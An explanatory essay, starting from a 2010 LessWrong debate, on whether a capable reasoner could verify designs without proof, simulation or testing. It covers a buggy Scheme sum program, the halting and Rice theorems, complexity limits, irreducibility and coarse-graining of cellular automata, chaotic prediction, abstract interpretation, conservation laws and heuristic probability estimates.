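# Whether reasoning alone can verify a technical design without proof, simulation or testing

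## The question and the exchange that posed it

In engineering and computing, verification means establishing, to a stated degree of confidence, that a design has a stated property. Engineers can prove mathematically that the property follows from the design. They can simulate the design by computing how a model of it would behave. They can also test it by building it, or running it if it is a program, and observing what happens. Large projects usually combine these methods because each takes work and leaves some questions unanswered.

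A very capable reasoner might be able to read the plans for a new program, machine or technique and know that it will work, without proof, simulation or trial. Whether this is possible matters in any field where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. It also matters for forecasts about advanced AI, because a system that could skip trials could invent things as fast as it can think, instead of waiting for experiments.

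### A dispute about simulation

Users of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued over this possibility in the comments on *Dreams of AIXI* (jacob_cannell, 2010), an essay posted on 30 August that drew 143 comments. In the essay, jacob_cannell claimed that simulation is the core of intelligence. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It searches through the programs that reproduce everything it has observed, gives a program *l* bits long a weight of 2^(−*l*), so that short programs count for most, and acts on what they predict. jacob_cannell concluded that any sufficiently powerful intelligence, whatever its goals, will run a great many simulations, and applied the idea to software in the comments, arguing that in general the only way to know fully what a program will do is to simulate the whole of it.

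A commenter called rhollerith objected to the word "fully". The owner of a chess program wants to know that it follows the rules and wins or draws as often as possible. A bank wants its software to refuse unauthorized transactions, leave an audit trail, and never create or destroy money. The commenter held that a programmer can establish short lists of properties like these without running anything, by developing a proof of correctness together with the program. He or she had in mind programming methodology, a line of research that John McCarthy, Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra began in the 1960s. On this view, people test and debug because too few programmers have the skill to write such proofs, and a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) would have that skill.

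jacob_cannell answered with a graphics chip of three billion transistors, whose designers have to simulate it in detail and eventually build it. If rhollerith really had a better way, he added, perhaps rhollerith should start a company. rhollerith replied that the claim was about superintelligences, and put a probability of about 0.9 on the mainstream techniques staying in heavy use for as long as civilization relies on human designers. Another commenter under *Dreams of AIXI* was blunter, and wrote that there is no substitute for testing.

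rhollerith then restated the position in a stronger form. However complicated a program or a microprocessor is, and however much a superintelligence wants to know about it, the superintelligence will almost certainly not bother to run or simulate it, because much better ways will exist. Some of those ways would probably need neither proofs nor simulation, "although I would not want to have to imagine what they would be". To this jacob_cannell replied that "imagining things alone does not make them exist". He also argued that a perfect simulation of a physical system needs a quantum computer with at least as many qubits as the system, and at least as much time and energy, so that nobody can be 100% certain a thing will work until somebody builds it. A third participant pointed out that building it does not bring certainty either, since one usually cannot test every possible set of inputs.

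The two main disputants disagreed partly because they wanted to know different things. jacob_cannell was thinking of a single run, such as how an aircraft flies at 20,000 feet or what picture a rendering engine draws from a given 3D model. In these cases the designer wants the whole output, and jacob_cannell argued that no general method predicts it faster than the program itself produces it. rhollerith agreed, but was thinking of a few properties that hold across all runs. Learning something about every run can be a much smaller task than computing one if the program was chosen to be easy to understand, though jacob_cannell said it was vastly larger.

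### The ten-dollar program

The thread had also touched on the halting theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. rhollerith's answer was that a programmer does not have to deal with every program, only with the ones that he or she picks. As an illustration the commenter picked one, and offered $10 to anyone who could name an input on which it would fail to halt or fail to add up a list of numbers. rhollerith had never run it. It is in Scheme, a small programming language of the Lisp family:

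```
(define (sum list)
  (cond ((equal '() list) 0)
        (#t (+ (car list)
               (sum (cdr list))))))
```

A list in Scheme is a chain of pairs. Each pair holds an item and a pointer to the rest of the chain, and the last pair points to the empty list, written `'()`.

The first line defines a procedure called `sum` that takes an argument named `list`. The second line begins a `cond`, which selects the first case whose condition is true. In its first case, if the list is empty, the result is 0. The third line begins with `#t`, Scheme's symbol for "true", so it serves as "otherwise". It starts an addition with the first item in the list, which `car` returns. The fourth line supplies the other number by calling `sum` on the rest of the list, which `cdr` returns. Given the list (3 4 5), the procedure should compute 3 + (4 + (5 + 0)) and return 12.

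A commenter called wnoise answered the challenge by giving the program a circular list, in which the last pair points back to an earlier one. However often the program takes the rest of the list, it never reaches `'()`, so the case that returns 0 never applies, and `sum` keeps calling itself until the machine runs out of memory.

rhollerith called this a nice catch, but maintained that a slightly more careful choice of language, Scheme without circular lists, would have left no effective answer to the challenge. When someone remarked that this is why people will go on needing debuggers (tools for inspecting a program as it runs), rhollerith pointed out that wnoise had found the flaw without one. That is a fair point, and it counts for rhollerith's side. A reader found an input on which the program never finishes by thinking about the program.

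The concession may have been too generous. The Scheme standard defines a list as finite and ending in the empty list, so a circular chain of pairs is not a list by that definition. Whether wnoise had found a fault in the program or loose wording in the bet depends on what "list" means.

The program has another fault, which nobody in the *Dreams of AIXI* thread mentioned. It uses the name `equal`, which belongs to Common Lisp, a related language; the standard Scheme procedure is `equal?`. A typical Scheme system will accept the definition, because it does not look up `equal` until somebody runs the program. A single run would have revealed the fault, since the program stops with an error on the second line for any list, even an empty one. Every input would therefore have won the $10, even if circular lists had been banned.

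The slip is only one character long, the method of adding is sound, and a reasoner much more careful than a person would presumably not make it. Still, the author was confident enough to offer money, and at least one reader looked for problems and found some, yet both overlooked the missing question mark. Someone who had only run the program on ordinary lists would have fixed the name in seconds, but might never have thought of the circular case.

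### What each method would establish

A *specification* is a statement of what a design is supposed to do, and people verify the design against it. rhollerith's was a single loose sentence. A tighter one would be that, for every finite list of whole numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the program halts and returns *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ. This excludes circular lists, as well as rounded decimals, where the order of the additions can change the last digits of the answer. If the user cares about one of those cases, a program can meet the specification and still not do what the user needs.

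An *informal argument* is reasoning in ordinary language or mathematics that a reader, and not a machine, has to check. The natural one for `sum` goes by induction on the length of the list:

- If the list has no items, the second line returns 0, which is the sum of no numbers.
- Suppose the program is right for every list of *n* numbers. Given a list of *n* + 1 numbers, it adds the first to the result for the remaining *n*, and by assumption that result is right.
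- The program is therefore right for lists of every finite length. It halts because each call receives a list one item shorter than the last.

These few sentences cover infinitely many lists, and reading them takes less time than running the program once on a list of a billion numbers. They also show that the circular list is a problem because it has no length to count down from. But a reader following the argument takes `equal` to mean "is the same as", because the author plainly meant that, and so misses the fault.

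A *formal proof* is a derivation in a fixed logic in which a machine can check every step. To write one here, someone would have to express the rules of Scheme, the program and the specification in the logic's notation, then break the induction above into small steps. If they fed the program's exact text into a formal definition of Scheme, the proof would fail, because the definition would have no entry for `equal` without its question mark. If they first translated the program by hand, they would probably write ordinary equality, and the proof would succeed for a slightly different program. `sum` also keeps one unfinished addition for each item in the list, so a long enough list will exhaust a real machine's memory, which a proof about an ideal machine with unlimited memory does not cover.

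A *simulation* computes the successive states of a model of the design. Working through (3 4 5) on paper is a small simulation whose states are the partial sums. A simulation covers one input at a time, and its result depends on the model. A person who traces the program by hand and takes `equal` to mean equality will get 12 and see nothing wrong. For an aircraft, the model is a set of equations for the airflow, which can differ from the real airflow in more ways.

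jacob_cannell used the word much more widely, and held that "thought itself is a form of simulation". On that usage nobody can reason about a design without simulating it, and rhollerith is wrong by definition. The narrower sense is more useful here. The induction is then an example of reasoning that is not simulation, since it never computes the states of any particular run.

To *test* a design is to run or build all or part of it and observe what happens. For example, typing the program into a Scheme system and trying it on (3 4 5) exposes the missing question mark even if nobody suspected one. The great advantage of tests is that the real system brings in facts the tester had not thought about. Their weakness is that they often cannot cover every case. Lists of just two 64-bit whole numbers give 2^128 cases, about 3.4 × 10^38, which would take some 10^22 years to test at a billion a second.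 With the circular list, an observer who knows nothing else about the program also cannot tell, while it is still running, whether it is slow or will never stop.

### Certainty and enough confidence to act

The argument that nobody can be 100% certain before building is weaker than it seems, because none of these methods gives certainty. Tests leave some inputs untried. A proof depends on its specification, the software that checks it and the hardware that will run the program. A machine that worked yesterday can break today. The third participant in the *Dreams of AIXI* thread recognized that building, like reasoning, would fail a standard of certainty.

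How confident a designer needs to be before going ahead depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the design has a fault which a test would reveal, *L* the loss if the fault turns up in use, and *c* the cost of the test. Skipping the test makes sense when *pL* < *c*. In the bet, *L* was $10. If a trial run costs two cents' worth of somebody's time, rhollerith should have skipped it only if the chance of a fault was below 0.002, or one in 500, which is a demanding standard for code that nobody has run.

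The same inequality counts against rhollerith's prediction that a superintelligence would hardly ever *bother* to run things, which is a stronger claim than that it could manage without running them. Where a run takes almost no time or money, as with most small programs, even a tiny chance of error is reason enough to do one. The prediction looks more plausible where a trial is very expensive, as with a bridge or a spacecraft. But a failure there usually causes a large loss too, and whether the design works depends on materials, loads and weather, which a designer generally knows less well than a programmer knows the rules of Scheme.

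### Three claims

rhollerith's comments contain three claims, which need quite different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a reasoner can know some properties of some designs without running them. One sound example is enough to establish this. The ten-dollar program, with its question mark restored, is a good candidate because the induction shows that it halts on every finite list, given enough memory. jacob_cannell did not really dispute this. He agreed that people can write programs that can be formally verified, and said that his own argument was about something else.

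A much larger claim is that this kind of reasoning can establish everything a designer needs to know. rhollerith came close to saying so, holding that the prediction applies however complicated the design is and whatever the superintelligence wants to find out. A four-line program does little to support this, because its behavior follows almost entirely from rules that people wrote and published in advance, whereas a new drug or alloy depends on facts that perhaps nobody knows. A single design with one important property that only a trial could reveal would refute the universal claim, though rhollerith's "almost certainly" allows for some exceptions.

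The remaining claim is that there are methods other than proof, simulation and testing. It could be false even if reasoning were enough for every design, since proofs alone might be enough, and it could be true but make little difference if the other methods were weak. If "proof" meant only formal proof, any informal argument would make the claim true, and rhollerith did point out that nobody in the exchange had formally verified anything. But the researchers rhollerith cited wrote many of their correctness proofs for human readers, so it is more natural to count informal mathematical arguments as proofs too. The kind of method rhollerith had in mind would then have to be something else, and nobody in the thread gave an example.

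## What computation theory rules out

Computation theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with what computers can calculate and how many steps they need. It includes proofs that certain methods cannot exist, and jacob_cannell had these in mind when he wrote that there is no mathematical shortcut to knowing what a program will do. The proofs cover every procedure a computer could carry out, including those nobody has thought of yet, so a superintelligence running on a computer could not escape them. However, most of them rule out only methods that must work for every program, and a designer seldom needs such a method.

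### The halting theorem

The halting theorem goes back to work that the mathematician Alan Turing did in 1936. The usual proof takes a program that supposedly predicts whether other programs stop, and builds from it a program that it gets wrong:

1. Suppose that a program `halts(p, x)` always returns the right answer: "yes" if program *p* eventually stops on input *x*, and "no" if it runs forever.
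2. Write a second program, `contrary(p)`, which takes the text of a program *p* and computes `halts(p, p)`, that is, whether *p* stops when its input is its own text. If the answer is "yes", `contrary` goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", it stops.
3. Run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` returns "yes", `contrary` runs forever, and if `halts` returns "no", `contrary` stops. The answer is wrong either way, so `halts` cannot exist.

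This shows that every candidate for `halts` fails on some program. It does not produce a single program on which all candidates fail, and a person who reads a particular `contrary` may easily see what it does. The theorem is therefore compatible with rhollerith's position that a programmer can pick a program and know that it halts. A programming language can even guarantee halting, for example by allowing only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Every language with such a guarantee leaves out some calculations that an ordinary always-halting program can do, though few of these come up in practice.

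The theorem does imply a limit for single programs: for any set of mathematical axioms that a computer can list and that prove only true statements, at least one program runs forever although the axioms cannot prove that it does. If the axioms could prove this for every program that runs forever, a computer could decide whether any given program stops by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof would turn up. But no computer can decide this for every program. A reasoner can add stronger axioms, but needs some reason to trust them, and the stronger set will still be unable to prove that some other program runs forever.

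A real computer has limited memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A program confined to that memory, with no further input, must either stop within that many steps or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. But nobody can wait that long, so for real machines, how much work it takes to find an answer matters more than whether one exists.

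### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University, Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting theorem to other properties of a program's behavior, such as "never creates or destroys money". He proved that if some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, does not cover properties of a program's text, such as "contains a loop".

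The proof shows that any such checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program adds up lists correctly. To find out whether some program *p* stops on input *x*, we could write a new program that first runs *p* on *x*, throws away the result, and then adds up its own list correctly. If *p* stops, the new program adds correctly. If *p* never stops, the new program never gets as far as adding. By checking the new program, the tool would therefore tell us whether *p* stops on *x*, which no tool can do for every program and input.

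Software tools that check programs deal with this limit by making errors in only one direction. A cautious tool approves a program only when it can establish that the program is safe, so it also rejects some safe programs. Programmers can usually tolerate this because they can rewrite a rejected program more plainly. It is a much bigger problem for anyone judging a program that somebody else wrote, perhaps to hide something, or that an automatic search produced. rhollerith's prediction covered any program that might interest a superintelligence, however complicated. The reply that designers choose understandable programs does not help with programs that the superintelligence did not choose.

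### Predicting a program faster than it runs

Both sides accepted that no general method predicts a program's output faster than running the program. A similar claim is true, and its proof resembles that of the halting theorem.

Suppose a predictor *F* gives the right output for every program that halts. For any number of steps *t*, say a trillion, we can write a program *D* that takes the text of a program *p* and runs *F* for at most *t* steps to predict what *p* will output when given its own text. If *F* answers within *t* steps, *D* outputs something different. Otherwise, *D* outputs 0. When *D* is given its own text, any prediction *F* made within *t* steps would be wrong, so *F* must take longer than *t* steps. But *D* itself needs only *t* steps plus the work of counting them, so *F* cannot predict *D*'s output much faster than *D* produces it.

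Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) proved a more general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. They considered Turing machines, simple idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes, and asked how many steps a machine needs to print the first *n* digits of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Let *T*(*n*) and *U*(*n*) be two time limits, each a well-behaved function such as a power of *n*. If *T*(*n*)²/*U*(*n*) approaches zero as *n* grows, then some machine can print a sequence within *U*(*n*) steps that no machine can print within *T*(*n*) steps. The theorem applies, for example, when *T*(*n*) = *n*² and *U*(*n*) = *n*⁵, because the ratio is then 1/*n*.

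Their proof constructs a machine that goes through a list of all the machines that keep to the shorter time limit. It simulates each one for long enough to obtain one of its digits and prints the opposite digit in that place, so its sequence differs from that of every machine on the list. The square allows for the extra time that simulation takes, because a machine with a fixed number of tapes has to imitate machines with any number of them. Later versions of the theorem need a smaller gap.

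Two other results in the same paper bear on the claim. First, Hartmanis and Stearns showed that any machine can be made to run twice as fast, or a thousand times, by packing several symbols into one square of tape and enlarging the control unit. "Faster than the program itself" therefore has to mean faster by a factor that keeps growing. Second, no procedure can decide, for every sequence, whether some machine can print it within a given time limit, so there is no general mechanical way to find out whether a shortcut exists. Suppose a machine prints zeros for as long as some program *p* keeps running, and switches to a sequence that can only be printed very slowly if *p* stops. Its output can be printed quickly exactly when *p* never stops, and no procedure can determine that for every program.

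Particular programs can still have shortcuts. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time makes about a billion additions when *n* is a billion. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same total, 500,000,000,500,000,000, with one addition, one multiplication and one halving. It works because the first and last numbers add up to *n* + 1, as do the second and the second-last, and so on. Someone who knows this can predict the program's output for every *n* without running it, and the larger *n* is, the more additions they avoid.

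A cryptographic hash function scrambles a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, and is meant to leave no usable pattern connecting the two. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. If a program hashes a message with SHA-256, hashes the result, and repeats this a billion times, there is no published way to get the final string without going through essentially all the steps in order. But nobody has proved that no such method exists. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some tasks have no large shortcut, but the tasks in its proof are artificial, and repeated SHA-256 hashing may still have one. Cryptographers' long record of failed attempts to find a shortcut is good evidence that none exists, but it is not a proof.

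Long searches for a fast method sometimes succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes mathematicians' very long search for a way to tell whether a number is prime. In 2004, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a method that always gives the answer in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the number of digits. Finding a number's factors is a closely related task, but nobody knows a method with such a bound on an ordinary computer or has proved that one is impossible. By comparison, Euclid's ancient method can tell whether two 400-digit numbers have a common factor greater than 1 in at most about 2,000 divisions.

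So jacob_cannell could not use complexity theory to show that his example, a graphics chip with three billion transistors, has to be simulated. But the lack of an impossibility proof also gave rhollerith no particular reason to expect a shortcut.

### Properties with no short proof

A design may have the property its owner wants and still have no short proof of it. Suppose a safety controller has 300 on-off inputs and must never open two particular valves at the same time. If the controller is faulty, an engineer can show this by writing down one combination of inputs that opens both valves, and anyone can check it quickly. No single combination can show that the controller is safe, and there are 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, far more than anyone could list.

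*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the evidence's length and the checking time are bounded by some fixed power of the question's size. "Can this controller open both valves?" is in NP. The opposite question, "Is this controller safe?", is in *coNP*, the class for which every "no" has such evidence.

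Many safe controllers do have short proofs of safety. Perhaps a single lever moves both valves, so that opening one always closes the other. If NP and coNP were the same class, every safe controller would have a short proof of some kind. Most complexity theorists believe that they are different. If so, then whatever system of quickly checkable proofs a reasoner adopts, there are safe controllers whose shortest proofs in that system grow faster than any fixed power of the controller's size. Nobody has proved this, though, and a proof would also settle the famous question of whether P, the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly, is the same as NP. (If P equaled NP, coNP would equal NP as well.)

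The asymmetry explains why the ten-dollar program was easier to attack than to defend. wnoise needed to name only one input. A reader who looks for faults and finds none has no comparable evidence unless they also have an argument that covers all the inputs.

The length of a proof also depends on the concepts available to whoever writes it. Obviously, *n* + 1 pigeons can't fit into *n* holes without two of them sharing. But in *resolution*, a simple proof system that underlies many automatic checkers, even the shortest proof of this fact grows exponentially with *n*. Richer systems that can express counting have short proofs of it. This supports rhollerith's position, since a superintelligence might well have concepts that allow short proofs for designs that people think are hopeless to verify. If NP and coNP differ, though, no set of concepts will allow short proofs for every design.

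For programs with no limit on their running time, no algorithm can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof can be. If one could, a computer could try all the proofs up to that limit and so solve the halting problem. A one-line claim about a program can therefore be true and provable, yet have no proof short enough for anyone to write out.

### Irreducible systems and coarse descriptions

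In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) called a system *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is to simulate it step by step or watch it. He reasoned that predicting a system faster than it unfolds takes more sophisticated computations than the system carries out, and that no predictor can do this if the system can act as a general-purpose computer. He conjectured that irreducible systems are common in physics and that reducibility "may well be the exception rather than the rule". He also allowed that some questions about irreducible systems might have easier answers.

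Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* gives a slightly looser definition, in which predicting the outcome takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes. In a sense there is always a formula for the outcome, since one can write all the steps as one enormous expression, but Wolfram counts a formula as a shortcut only if it is simple and easy to evaluate, like *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

His main examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells that are either white or black. At every step, each cell takes a new color that depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the new color for each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Some soon settle into a fixed or repeating pattern. Others keep producing patterns that look random, and rule 110 can carry out any computation given the right starting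 row. But even rule 110 is easy to predict from some starting rows, such as a completely white one, which stays white forever.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, replied that people usually want only an approximate description, which can be predictable even if the details are not. They tried to *coarse-grain* each rule by dividing the row into blocks of *N* cells and replacing each block with a single cell, according to a fixed scheme. The attempt succeeds if there is a simpler rule for the blocks such that converting to blocks and running the block rule once always gives the same result as running the original rule for *N* steps and then converting.

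Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. It makes a cell black if all three cells in its neighborhood are black, or if only the left or only the right neighbor is. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three of its cells were. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbors were black. This happens because three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. A long black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, and no new stretch of three ever forms. A stretch of 1,001 black cells shrinks to one cell after 500 steps, whatever happens around it.

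Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and color-reversed versions. They did not know whether this was for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason.

The 240 rules are not necessarily all predictable, because in many cases the block description is as complicated as the original. The researchers also did not know whether rule 146 is irreducible. The only elementary rule they knew to be proven irreducible was rule 110, and their predictable description of it is trivial. It relies on the fact that the pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears after the first row, so it answers with certainty a question that few people would ask.

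Two years later, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example, a 14-color automaton that can imitate any other automaton. Using blocks of two cells, they reduced it to a four-color description in which nothing changes. This description shows three kinds of lasting structure and omits the rest. The automaton's inventors had left part of its rule table blank, and the result depends on Israeli and Goldenfeld's choice to fill the blanks with a rule that leaves the cell unchanged. They also gave numerical evidence that almost all automata have some coarse description if the blocks are large enough, but could not prove the general connection they suspected behind it.

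Finding these coarse descriptions takes a lot of computing because, with two colors and blocks of *N* cells, there are 2^(2^*N*) possible schemes. Complete searches of the elementary rules had therefore been limited to blocks of four. At one millisecond per scheme, blocks of seven would take about 10^28 years. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a program that completed the search for blocks of seven on a laptop by abandoning a whole family of schemes as soon as it met a contradiction. The work found 56 new links between rules, all with blocks of five or six, but still no coarse description for the same 16 rules as before. Whether those rules can be coarse-grained remains open, since there is no known method of proving that a rule has no coarse description at any block size.

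A coarse description of a system can answer some of a designer's questions but not others. Israeli and Goldenfeld observed that the system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and that people can choose only among those. An engineer can use rule 128, a coarse description of rule 146, to work out how fast a large black stretch shrinks, but not to find the color of the millionth cell after a million steps, unless that cell lies in such a stretch. An approximate description of a bank's software may likewise omit the detail needed to account for every cent.

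### Sensitivity to starting conditions

Irreducibility would be an obstacle even to somebody who knew the starting state exactly, and in many physical systems nobody does. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A ventilation engineer can ignore this because averages such as temperature and pressure are enough, but averages don't help when the result depends on a single path.

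Heninger (2023) worked out such a case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He simplified a pinball table to three disks at the corners of a triangle, with no friction and perfect bounces. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm.

Two balls on parallel paths a distance *d* apart hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this angle, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is five times the original distance. After *N* bounces, the distance has grown by a factor of at least 5^*N*. An initial uncertainty of 10^(−10) m, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm after 12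 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the center of the next disk while the other missed it.

More intelligence helps very little in predicting the path of a bouncing ball. Suppose for simplicity that each bounce multiplies the error by ten. An uncertainty of one millionth of a metre then grows to a metre after six bounces, and measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely delays this by only three bounces. Heninger argues that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict eight bounces better than people can, but that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position and speed precisely enough to predict much beyond twelve.

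This limits what reasoning can do, but it does not give testing an advantage. A trial launch shows where the ball went that time, but a ball launched from an atom's width away can end up somewhere else. A thousand launches would show how often the ball leaves on each side, but a simulation with slightly varied starts could estimate that too.

Designers can also choose systems in which errors shrink. Heninger notes that expert pinball players similarly catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it back, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. If each stage of a machine halves any error, ten stages reduce an error of one metre to less than a millimetre, so the designer hardly needs to know the starting state. Computer chips work this way. A circuit that receives a slightly weak 1 sends out a full-strength 1, so small voltage disturbances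 die out instead of building up. This is why a billion rounds of hashing give the same string every time, even though changing one bit of the message would change the string completely.

Designers do not have a free choice, however, because a ship has to cope with the waves it meets and a drug with the patient's body. A ship's designer can shape the hull to right itself after most waves, and can be confident that it will without predicting any particular wave. But that confidence depends on knowing how large the waves get and how the finished hull responds to them, which are facts about the world that no theorem about computation supplies.

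## Methods between proof and simulation

rhollerith thought that some ways of knowing what a design will do would need neither proofs nor simulation, but gave no example. A few existing methods look as though they might qualify: calculating with whole sets of values, appealing to the conservation of energy, estimating probabilities by deduction, and learning to predict computations from the results of other computations.

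### Running a program on sets of values

*Abstract interpretation* is a way of working out what a program can do on all its inputs at once. Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory in *Abstract Interpretation* (1977). The analyst replaces each value in the program with a description of a set of values, then goes through the program calculating with those descriptions.

An interval is about the simplest useful description. Suppose a program receives a whole number *x* between 0 and 10 and divides 100 by *x*·*x* + 1. An interval analysis goes like this:

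- *x* lies in [0, 10].
- *x*·*x* therefore lies in [0, 100].
- *x*·*x* + 1 therefore lies in [1, 101].

Since 0 is not in [1, 101], the program never divides by zero. The analysis would take no longer if *x* could be anything up to a billion.

The interval [1, 101] contains numbers such as 3 that *x*·*x* + 1 never equals. This is allowed, because the method only requires that each description include every value that can occur. If each operation meets this requirement, so does the whole program. But the extra values can cause false alarms. To work out *x* − *x*, the analysis subtracts [0, 10] from [0, 10] and gets [−10, 10], because intervals do not record that both numbers are the same *x*. If a program divides by *x* − *x* + 1, which is always 1, the analysis puts the divisor in [−9, 11] and warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. Descriptions that also record how variables are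 related would remove this alarm but require more computing. Because of Rice's theorem, no choice of description removes every false alarm for every program.

Following a loop with intervals could take as many steps as running it, so the analyzer uses a shortcut called *widening*. Suppose a counter *i* starts at 0, and a loop adds 1 to it while it is below 1,000. The interval for *i* begins as [0, 0] and grows to [0, 1], then [0, 2]. The analyzer then widens it to [0, ∞) and goes through the loop once more. Only values up to 999 can enter the loop, so adding 1 gives at most 1,000 and the interval shrinks to [0, 1000]. The loop stops only when *i* is at least 1,000, so *i* must be exactly 1,000 afterwards. The analysis would take the same number of steps for a loop with a trillion repetitions.

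Patrick Cousot and colleagues later built Astrée, an analyzer for programs that control machinery. In 2003 it showed that the Airbus A340's 132,000-line primary flight-control software contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero. This result does not establish whether the software flies the aircraft well.

Israeli and Goldenfeld required their coarse descriptions of cellular automata to stay exact at every step, and they found no such description for some rules. Abstract interpretation allows descriptions that lose information, so it always produces an answer, but the answer may be too vague to use.

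### Symmetry and conservation laws

Inventors have often proposed wheels that are supposed to turn forever. In a typical design, hinged weights swing outward on one side of the wheel and fold inward on the other, so the outer weights always seem to have more leverage. With enough hinges and levers, the mistake is hard to find by tracing the forces on each part.

Conservation of energy shows, without a simulation, that a wheel driven only by the weights attached to it must slow down. A 1 kg weight that falls 2 m releases about 20 joules, and lifting it back takes the same amount, whatever path it follows. After one full turn every weight is back where it started, so gravity has supplied no net energy, while friction has removed some. This argument holds for any number of weights.

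The law of conservation of energy itself follows from a symmetry. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, for a very broad class of physical theories, every continuous symmetry of the laws gives a conserved quantity. If the laws are the same at all times, energy is conserved. But people had to find out by observation that the laws of nature do stay the same, and that they belong to the class the theorem covers.

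Arguments of this kind are much more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them, because a bridge obeys every conservation law whether it stands or falls. The designer also has to know every route by which energy can enter. In the 1760s the London jeweler James Cox built a clock that nobody needed to wind, because changes in air pressure moved a large quantity of mercury that wound it. Somebody who correctly assumed that the clock needed a source of energy, but didn't know about this one, could have wrongly dismissed the clock as a perpetual motion machine.

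Programs can have conserved quantities too. If every operation in a bank's software takes from one account exactly what it adds to another, the total never changes, regardless of the number or order of transfers. A programmer only has to check each kind of operation once to establish that the software never creates or destroys money, which is one of the properties rhollerith listed. The software could still send money to the wrong account.

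Symmetry alone can also leave the outcome open. If a perfectly round pencil stands on its point, there is no reason for it to fall north rather than south, but it will fall in some direction. Symmetry supports at most the claim that all directions are equally likely. People often guess that outcomes are equally likely even where they know of no exact symmetry, because they have found no reason to expect one more than another.

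### The presumption of independence

A *heuristic argument* is a reasoned estimate that further argument may revise and that has no guaranteed limit on its error. Such arguments are common in number theory and computer science, but according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), few people have tried to formalize their rules. Christiano, Neyman and Xu worked on this problem in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. Their central principle is that if we have estimates for the probabilities of *A* and *B* but know nothing about how they are related, the default estimate for the probability of both is P(*A*) × P(*B*).

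Suppose a circuit sounds an alarm only when three internal bits are all 1, and each bit is 1 half of the time. With no other information, we would estimate the probability of an alarm as 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. If we then read the circuit and find that two of the bits come from the same wire, and so are always equal, the estimate rises to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If we instead found that one bit was always the opposite of another, the estimate would fall to 0.

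Engineers can estimate the reliability of backup systems by multiplying failure probabilities. If each of three hydraulic systems fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. United Airlines Flight 232 was a DC-10, an airliner with three separate hydraulic systems. In 1989 its tail engine broke apart and the damage disabled all three, so the failures were not independent.

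The presumption often works well even for systems whose details are chaotic. Christiano and colleagues imagined 15 frictionless balls that start on the left half of a pool table, each moving at 1 m per second in a random direction. They asked how likely it is that most of the balls will be on the left after 20 seconds. Describing the table exactly takes 60 numbers, and small errors grow quickly, as on Heninger's pinball table. If the balls are treated as independent, the calculation only has to follow the probability distribution of one ball's position and velocity, which are four numbers. Within 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either side, so the answer is very close to 50%. The work does not increase with the number of balls, so the calculation would be no harder for 10^20 gas molecules, which nobody could simulate one by one.

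Even here the presumption leaves out an extremely unlikely case, in which every ball starts out moving almost exactly parallel to the center line and the balls may never collide or cross it. After a long time *t*, this case accounts for most of the remaining bias toward the left. The true bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^15, much more slowly than the exponential decay given by the heuristic calculation.

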